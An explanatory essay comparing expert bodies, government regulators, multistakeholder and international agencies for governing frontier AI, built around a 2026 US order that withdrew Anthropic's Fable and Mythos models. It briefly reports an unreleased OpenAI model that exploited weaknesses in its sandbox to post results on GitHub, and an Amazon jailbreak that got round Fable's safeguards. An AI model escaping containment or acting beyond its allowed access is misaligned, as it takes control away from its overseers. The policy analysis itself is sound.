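# Who should govern advanced AI: expert bodies, public regulators, multistakeholder bodies and international agencies compared

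## What governing advanced AI involves, and the bodies that might do it

Governing advanced AI means setting safety standards for AI models, testing them, deciding whether companies may release them, and enforcing those decisions. It deals mainly with frontier models, which are at or near the limit of current capability. Lawmakers and researchers usually identify these models by the amount of computing power used to train them or by their benchmark scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build them. The same skill can be used for good or harm, so a model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in a hospital's software can also help a criminal find those flaws.

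Companies have mostly decided for themselves when such a model is safe enough to release. Many critics, and lately the companies' own heads, want someone else to have a say, but they disagree about who. The US government intervened in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to defend their software. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that government officials were notified several times in advance and did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended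 Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to an Anthropic source, they gave the company a 90-minute deadline at 1 pm. A formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

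In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access to it, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

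Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce had never before used the law's power over emerging technologies, an export control expert told Reuters in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly sends confidential "is informed" letters like this one to chip exporters, but had never sent one this broad. It is doubtful that the law reaches this far. A person who prompts Fable receives an answer but not the model itself, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

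The evidence for the order that people outside government have seen is thin. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's findings, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line", and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

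Officials gave their reasons only in pieces. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries might deploy the models. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and faulted it for dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When pressed on who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models. His answer fits poorly with Anthropic's later account that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old safeguards as well as its new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

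The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable's users regained access on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, with staff and computing power to help test them.

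A second intervention began before the first was over. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. OpenAI complied and opened a preview on 26 June to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July.

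Officials gave opposite answers about whether the government had approved these releases. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A week later, a White House official said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

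### The executive order of 2 June

The official was relying on an executive order that President Trump had signed ten days before the Fable letter. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to design a voluntary framework for showing some of those models to the government. The director of the National Security Agency will use the measurements to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can show the government a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before the public launch. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model with alarming skill in biology but none in hacking would fall outside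 it.

Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This gives the agencies no new power to impose such a requirement but does not ban one, although the White House official read it as a ban. A later clause expressly preserves whatever authority the agencies already have by law, and Lutnick used that kind of authority on 12 June.

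Critics dispute how voluntary the framework is, partly because few people have read it. Company representatives reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August, and Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The administration finalised the document that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unreleased in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Kessler's answer to a congressman gives the critics some support. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal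 to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Five tasks

Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* noted that the June episodes left open who should decide to stop a model, what evidence should trigger the decision and how the public would know it was justified. One body need not answer all three questions. The work of governing AI can be divided much as it is in road safety, where legislators set speed limits, garages test brakes, police stop drivers and courts hear complaints.

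**Writing standards** means deciding in advance what a developer must show and how much risk is too much. No agreed standard for jailbreaks existed in June, so Amazon, Anthropic and the government could disagree about whether the same finding mattered. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily other people could obtain the technique. If Anthropic's retests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure. The scale would be used to assess products made by the companies drafting it.

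**Testing** means finding out what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports thousands of hours of attempts to break Fable's safeguards before launch, by the company's own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once, and Amazon's jailbreak was narrow. Testing can show that a jailbreak is narrow, but not whether it is reason enough to withdraw a product that hundreds of millions of people can use.

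That judgement is part of **the release decision**, which covers whether, when and on what conditions a company may deploy a model. The answer is often between yes and no. Fable went to everyone with heavy safeguards, Mythos to a list of vetted organisations with lighter ones, and GPT-5.6 to a few companies first and the public two weeks later. Anthropic made the decision on 9 June and Lutnick in effect reversed it on 12 June. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks the moment of release is given too much importance. She told Axios that commercial pressure will tend to rush any pre-launch check, and that a model can leak or do harm inside the company before release. She would have assessors examine each company's most capable models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter.

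**Enforcement** means making sure a decision is followed, through inspections, fines or the power to take a model off the market. Commerce could do this in June only because it already had an export law it could use, and that law was poorly suited to the task. Lutnick said he was worried about foreign military intelligence, but his order also shut out a French hospital and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

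**Hearing appeals** means letting someone other than the original decision-maker review and overturn a decision. Nobody had that job in June, so Anthropic's practical remedy was to negotiate with the officials who had issued the order, and its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government in federal court on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. The June executive order gives developers no way to appeal, since it states that it creates no right enforceable in court.

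### Five kinds of body

Five kinds of organisation feature in proposals for doing this work, and each has a working model outside AI.

- An **expert body** draws its authority from its members' technical knowledge rather than from election or public appointment. In the version that people most often propose for AI, the industry pays for it and a public agency supervises it, which makes it a self-regulatory organisation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers on this basis.
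- A **government regulator** is a public agency with legal power to make rules, inspect and impose penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it, is one.
- A **private inspector** is a private organisation that tests products or audits companies, and it counts as licensed when a public authority approves and supervises it. British drivers meet licensed inspectors every year, when a government-authorised garage checks that their car is roadworthy.
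- A **multistakeholder body** gives companies, governments, civil society and technical experts a part in decisions in their own right. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, works like this.
- An **international agency** is an organisation that states create and give duties or powers across borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons.

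The heads of three AI companies each favour a different model from this list. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarises their proposals, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a FINRA for AI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an FAA, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an IAEA.

Any of the five could either advise or decide, and a body's name does not show which it does. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government, but when it tested Fable it could only report what it found. FINRA is a private organisation, yet it can bar a broker from the industry. A body is merely advisory if a developer can refuse to comply and lose nothing but some goodwill.

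The White House's request to OpenAI is hard to classify by that test. Formally it was advice, but it came within two weeks of an order that had taken a competitor's best models off the market. One person familiar with that order had already told Axios that the industry would learn from it that "Companies will not screw with the White House." A body with no formal power can end up making the decision if everyone knows that a more forceful body backs it.

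### Four yardsticks

The arguments for and against each kind of body come down largely to four qualities.

**Legitimacy** is the right to make decisions that others have reason to accept. Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that a body has this right, and a body can have either without the other. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from giving people a say in the decisions they must live under, usually through elections, while output legitimacy comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the decision-making process is competent, transparent, accountable and open to the views of the people it affects.

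The Fable order's record on these is mixed. An elected president's administration issued it under an act of Congress, which gives it some input legitimacy among Americans if the act does cover it. The foreign nationals it shut out cannot vote in American elections. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, as concluding that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The order did badly on throughput because it was issued in a confidential letter, with no published evidence and no hearing. Its output is impossible to judge without knowing what threat, if any, it averted.

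**Speed** covers how quickly a body can act on a warning, correct a mistake, and revise a standard that newer models have made outdated. The government ordered the shutdown little more than a day after Jassy's call, but took more than two weeks to reverse it.

**Technical competence** is the ability to judge a model on the evidence, including evidence the governing body produces itself. It requires skilled staff, computing power and access to the model. In June, a governing body would have needed to tell a narrow jailbreak from a universal one quickly, while also handling calls from several companies.

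**Accountability**, as the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Kessler gave an explanation and faced questions before the House committee, though he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the alarm. Consequences are harder to identify. Members of both parties criticised his bureau, which was then asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget by 147%.

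Accountability also guards against capture, in which a firm or politician sways the decisions of an overseer that should be independent of them. People suspected something similar in June. Amazon, whose warning set off the order, is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells cloud services to the government. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic since the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This doesn't prove that anyone acted from a bad motive, but without published reasons or an independent review, outsiders couldn't rule it out.

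These qualities can conflict, as speed and accountability did with the Fable letter. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application alongside Commerce. An "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval, and Kessler confirmed that this one went through no interagency review, so Lutnick could act within a day. Had the other three departments reviewed the letter, they might have asked whether older models could do what Amazon had made Fable do, and Fable's users might not have lost access for 18 days. But if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, attackers could have kept using it during the review.

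## The case for a body of experts

In June, cabinet officials had about a day to decide whether Amazon's jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify withdrawing Fable. Supporters of an expert body would give that judgement to specialists who test frontier models year-round. They argue mainly that most people who understand these models work for the companies that build them, and sometimes know things that outsiders could not know.

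OpenAI supplied an example in July, described in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). The company had been testing an unreleased model that could work alone on long tasks. It ran the model in a sandbox, a sealed environment that should have kept it off the wider internet. The model received conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment, one of which named the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI's existing tests had not covered this kind of behaviour, so the company paused the model's deployment and designed safeguards that follow an agent through a whole task. A regulator would have heard about the problem only when OpenAI chose to report it.

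Tests also go out of date quickly. A benchmark that nearly every new model passes can no longer be used to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. A federal agency that wants to change a rule usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and be ready to defend the result in court. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues for a private body because frontier AI moves "on a different clock" from federal rulemaking. A year earlier, the same newspaper ran a piece arguing that such bodies should be abolished because they are opaque and unaccountable and hold powers that belong to government.

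Testing a frontier model is also expensive, because it takes a lot of computing power and people whom AI companies want to hire too. Unlike CAISI, a private body can pay these people market salaries and hire them without political approval. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had dropped its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

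These are good reasons to have experts write and run the tests, but weaker reasons to let them decide whether to release a model, because how much risk the public should bear for a better model is not a technical question.

### Hassabis's Standards Body

Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who co-founded and runs Google DeepMind, published the most detailed version of the idea on 14 July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he asks the United States to set up a Standards Body as a public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight. He told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call" and that he wanted the body running by the end of the year, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

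Its board would include leading independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. Hassabis told Axios that most members should be independent, and that he had in mind winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, alongside people from industry and government. He has not said who would appoint them, which matters because many leading researchers have worked for AI companies, hold their shares or take their grants.

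Most of the Standards Body's money would come from the industry, and it would use this money to hire staff and buy computing power. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests that involve national security.

The body would then decide which models to examine by choosing a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer had published it. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Unlike a threshold based on computing power, one based on scores would catch a capable model trained with little computing power. But nobody can apply a score threshold until the model exists, whereas a developer knows roughly, before training starts, how much computing power it will use.

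A company with a Frontier-class model would become a "Frontier Lab". Hassabis would encourage such companies to publish technical details of their models, protect their systems from intruders, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. He expects them to welcome the label as a mark of prestige.

At first, Frontier Labs would share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. The body would test for skill in hacking, biology and other dangerous fields, and look for signs that a model deceives its users or tries to get around its safeguards. It would also check that the model reasons in words people can read. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could hand over its model the day before launch and still have taken part.

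The body would update its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", as Hassabis suggests, and retire those that had become too easy. At first, it would design the tests with the laboratories, so companies would be helping to write the tests for their own models. Later, it would build its own held-out tests, which developers would not see in advance and so could not train their models to pass.

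Review would become compulsory once the body's methods had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass review before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Companies would also work with the body to fix serious weaknesses found after release, such as Amazon's jailbreak.

The body's last and largest power would be to coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the danger grew serious enough. Hassabis devotes only a clause to this and doesn't say who would declare the danger, how long a slowdown would last or what would happen to a company that kept going.

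The proposal won support from people who seldom agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Kahn reports that even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed anything resembling a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about the US government's role in it.

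### How FINRA works

Hassabis's model, FINRA, is a private non-profit corporation. Federal law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join, so it has more than 3,000 member firms. These firms fund it through charges based on their revenue, staff numbers and trading volume.

Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board, and a public governor may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with small firms choosing three, large firms three and medium-sized firms one, so the biggest firms cannot fill every industry seat.

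FINRA's staff draft its new rules, and its board approves them. FINRA must then file each rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. The SEC publishes the rule for comment and, for most important rules, has to approve it before it takes effect. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules.

FINRA's examiners inspect firms and can demand their records. If they find wrongdoing, FINRA can bring a case before a hearing panel, which may fine or suspend a broker, bar them from the industry or expel a firm. The loser can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Anthropic was not offered a comparable process in June.

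The SEC's role has grown over the decades. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, the agency once held its power in reserve but now sets more of the rules and reviews more of the decisions. Courts have also pushed for more SEC oversight. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market on its own authority would invite the same legal challenge.

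FINRA therefore gets much of its power from the government. Its members can't leave without giving up their business, and its rules are binding because a public agency approved them. Critics still accuse it of being too lenient with the firms that fund it.

### From the Treasury plan to an industry body

For a few weeks in the summer, the administration seemed likely to provide the same support for AI. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking and AI companies wanted predictable treatment, so the plan would let both industries help set the safety standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but the president had not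 seen it. Officials still had to decide what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

The SEC was an odd choice, since its expertise is in company accounts and share trading. Kahn explains the choice by saying that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. But others do, such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body that writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid. Congress could give the same role for AI to an agency with more relevant knowledge.

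The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated the draft internally, but it went no further. Other technology companies had objected. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) cites reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, in which the Chinese journalist 李 retells The Information's reporting, adds that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

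The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies planned their own standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources. The authority's enforcement powers were also undefined, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

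Without the government, the plan would keep FINRA's funding model but lose most of what makes FINRA's decisions binding. No law would oblige a company to join, and no agency would approve the rules or hear appeals. A coordinated slowdown would also become harder to arrange, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court shielded the exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust suit because the SEC supervised them, a defense that a purely private authority could not use.

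Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, accused the leading American AI laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors writing them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could answer that objection by giving rivals and outsiders real votes, but they had not settled the membership rules when their plan for a standards body became public.

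### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power offers the most encouraging example of an industry policing itself. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission faulted both the industry and its regulator, and told the companies to set and police their own standards of excellence. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of the year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

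Roughly every two years, an INPO team spends about two weeks at each plant. The team includes engineers and operators on loan from other companies, who do the same jobs at their own plants and so are hard to mislead. It watches the staff at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but the heads of the member companies learn one another's grades. A poor grade also costs a company money, because the companies' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

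The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every US reactor, so each company had a stake in how well the others ran theirs.

That pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the directors that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO had seen the problem before the regulator did, but it got the changes it wanted only after the shutdown.

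AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO work. There are only a few frontier developers, and their staff know enough to inspect one another's models. What happens to one developer can also affect the others. Within two weeks of the order against Anthropic, the White House was asking OpenAI to hold back its own model. But electricity companies in 1979 mostly served separate territories and lost little by sharing what they knew. AI companies compete for the same customers, guard their methods closely and may gain business when a rival has to withdraw a product.

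Frontier AI lacks the other conditions. Developers have no common insurer that could charge them more for a bad safety grade. They also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They have only the Commerce Department, which once stretched an export law to cover a chatbot. AI researchers are still working out how to tell whether a model is safe, whereas INPO's inspectors knew what a well-run reactor looked like.

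### The Frontier Model Forum and independent scientists

AI companies already have a joint safety organisation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes technical guidance on testing and managing risk, and helped create a fund for safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

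The Forum cannot make a member submit a model for testing, penalise one that ignores its guidance or block a release. Amazon and Anthropic are both members, but in June the Forum had no authority to rule on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. According to 李, one person who has worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation.

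OpenAI has since helped found another, the Appia Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the foundation will turn international standards into detailed criteria that outside assessors can check. OpenAI also calls for a stronger CAISI in that document, so it at least does not present industry standards as a substitute for public testing.

An expert body can operate without industry money. About a hundred researchers work on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and some 30 governments back. They assess the evidence on AI's risks and deliberately do not recommend policy. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations.

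Groups like these are harder to dismiss as speaking for the industry, but they usually have less access, information and money. METR needs the companies' permission to examine a model before release and has accepted free use of their models for its tests. The *International AI Safety Report* relies largely on published research, so it could not have covered OpenAI's sandbox escape until the company disclosed it. Hassabis wants industry funding because it would pay for far more staff and computing power than independent scientists have. A compulsory levy could raise the same money without letting any company threaten to stop paying, but only a government can impose one.

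### From voluntary review to a condition of sale

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, objects to starting with a voluntary system. According to Kahn, he understands the pragmatic case for it but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. He also wants independent auditors to check whether companies have met the standards. A company under competitive pressure has the most reason to skip a voluntary review when it expects to do badly.

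Hassabis's reply is that nobody should make a test compulsory before knowing that it works. Under his plan, once a test works, companies would have to pass it to enter the American market, so they would give up a great deal by refusing. But he sets no deadline and doesn't say who would decide when the tests are good enough. A Standards Body that depends on companies' goodwill may also hesitate to ask for power over them.

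NERC's history gives both men some support. Power companies created it in 1968, after a large blackout, and for decades followed its standards voluntarily. In August 2003 another blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated several of those standards. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make such standards enforceable, and the first binding ones took effect in 2007. So a voluntary system can become law, and Congress was able to build on years of practice, but the change took nearly four decades and another major blackout.

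If the rule did become compulsory, it would cover a foreign company that wanted American customers as fully as it covered OpenAI. Kahn compares the possible effect to that of the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions on new medicines many other countries' regulators rely on heavily. If the American market were valuable enough, foreign developers might meet the Standards Body's requirements everywhere they sell.

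The rule would do much less to constrain a foreign developer that gives its model away. Americans could download the files from the internet whether or not the model had passed, and the developer may have no American sales to lose. The Standards Body could still stop US cloud companies from hosting the model, but that would inconvenience businesses more than criminals. Hassabis himself told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear capabilities.

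A rule for models sold in the United States would not cover foreign military models, because a government that builds a model for its own forces has no interest in selling it there. Kahn points out that such a model could still endanger people everywhere. The rule also does not clearly cover a system that the Pentagon commissions for itself, or one that a US company uses only on its own premises. OpenAI's model escaped from its sandbox before the company had released it to anyone.

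## The case for a government regulator

A body that controls only entry to the American market has little power over a model that its developer isn't selling yet, but a government can pass a law that binds the developer itself. Congress could require OpenAI to report an escape like July's within days, open its records to inspectors and stop using the model until they had finished. A private body can order these things only if the company has agreed to it or a law compels the company to obey, as with brokerages and FINRA.

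An inspector with a legal right of access can write a harsh report about a company without losing that access, whereas private evaluators such as METR have to worry that the company won't invite them back. Only a government can lawfully forbid a sale, fine a company that never accepted the rules or prosecute its executives.

Public authorities also answer for their mistakes in ways that private bodies don't. A company can ask a federal court to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary or unlawful. A congressional committee can question the agency's head, and voters can remove the government that made the appointment. Nobody outside the industry could vote out the board of a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up for themselves.

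The California Democrat Sara Jacobs argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that "no industry gets to police itself." In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) points to social media, where Congress let companies regulate themselves for a decade. His example also weakens the case for a government regulator, since the institution that failed was Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

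The Fable order is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to give the federal government more power. Supporters of a regulator can reply that Lutnick stretched an export law because Congress had given him nothing better. Officials who are alarmed by a model will find some way to stop it, and a proper statute would at least settle what they have to prove and who can overrule them. This is a good argument about procedure, but a weaker answer to the worry that a president will pressure the agency, since a statute can make that harder but not impossible.

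### Amodei's model: the Federal Aviation Administration

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show the FAA, through analysis and ground and flight tests, that the design meets published safety standards. The FAA can refuse to certify the design without proving that it is unsafe.

The FAA can also act after certification. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type. Its public directive described the failure and allowed each plane to fly again once it passed an approved inspection. The agency approved the inspection method 18 days after the grounding. Fable's users also waited 18 days, but the government never published its evidence or told them what Anthropic had to fix.

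Dario Amodei proposed a similar system for AI in June 2026. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if their makers get them wrong. Developers would have to put any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power through tests by a qualified third party. The tests would cover four dangers:

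- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- automated AI research, which could make the other three arrive sooner.

If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model or reverse its release. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to report safety incidents promptly and protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it.

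Amodei wants two limits on the power to block models. Officials could use it only for the four listed dangers, so they couldn't lawfully stop a model because they disliked its answers or because its maker had turned down a military contract. He also asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", though his list of proposals doesn't specify its form. The first limit would not have helped Anthropic much in June, because the government's complaint about Fable concerned hacking, one of the four dangers. Anthropic lacked a standard for how much hacking skill is too much, and someone independent to apply it.

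The comparison with aviation has weak points. Aircraft change slowly, and the FAA gives an airliner's maker five years to complete certification before the application lapses. AI companies replace their best models within months. Aviation engineers also know far more about why planes crash than AI researchers know about why models misbehave. A regulator can also let companies do too much of its work. The FAA left much of the safety assessment of the original 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

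Amodei doesn't expect aviation-style regulation to last. He thinks the most powerful AI systems may soon be more like nuclear material than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter controls.

### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

By October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would give the government much less power than Amodei's essay suggests. Politico obtained the confidential text and published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Officials could not block a model because of automated AI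 research, the fourth danger on Amodei's list. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce would then have to prove the danger to a court before it could stop the model.

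This is the reverse of the burden of proof in aviation. Suppose evaluators think a new model might help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but can't agree how likely that is or how soon it could happen. An FAA-style rule would require the developer to resolve the doubt before release, while Anthropic's draft would give the developer the benefit of the doubt and allow the model to go on sale.

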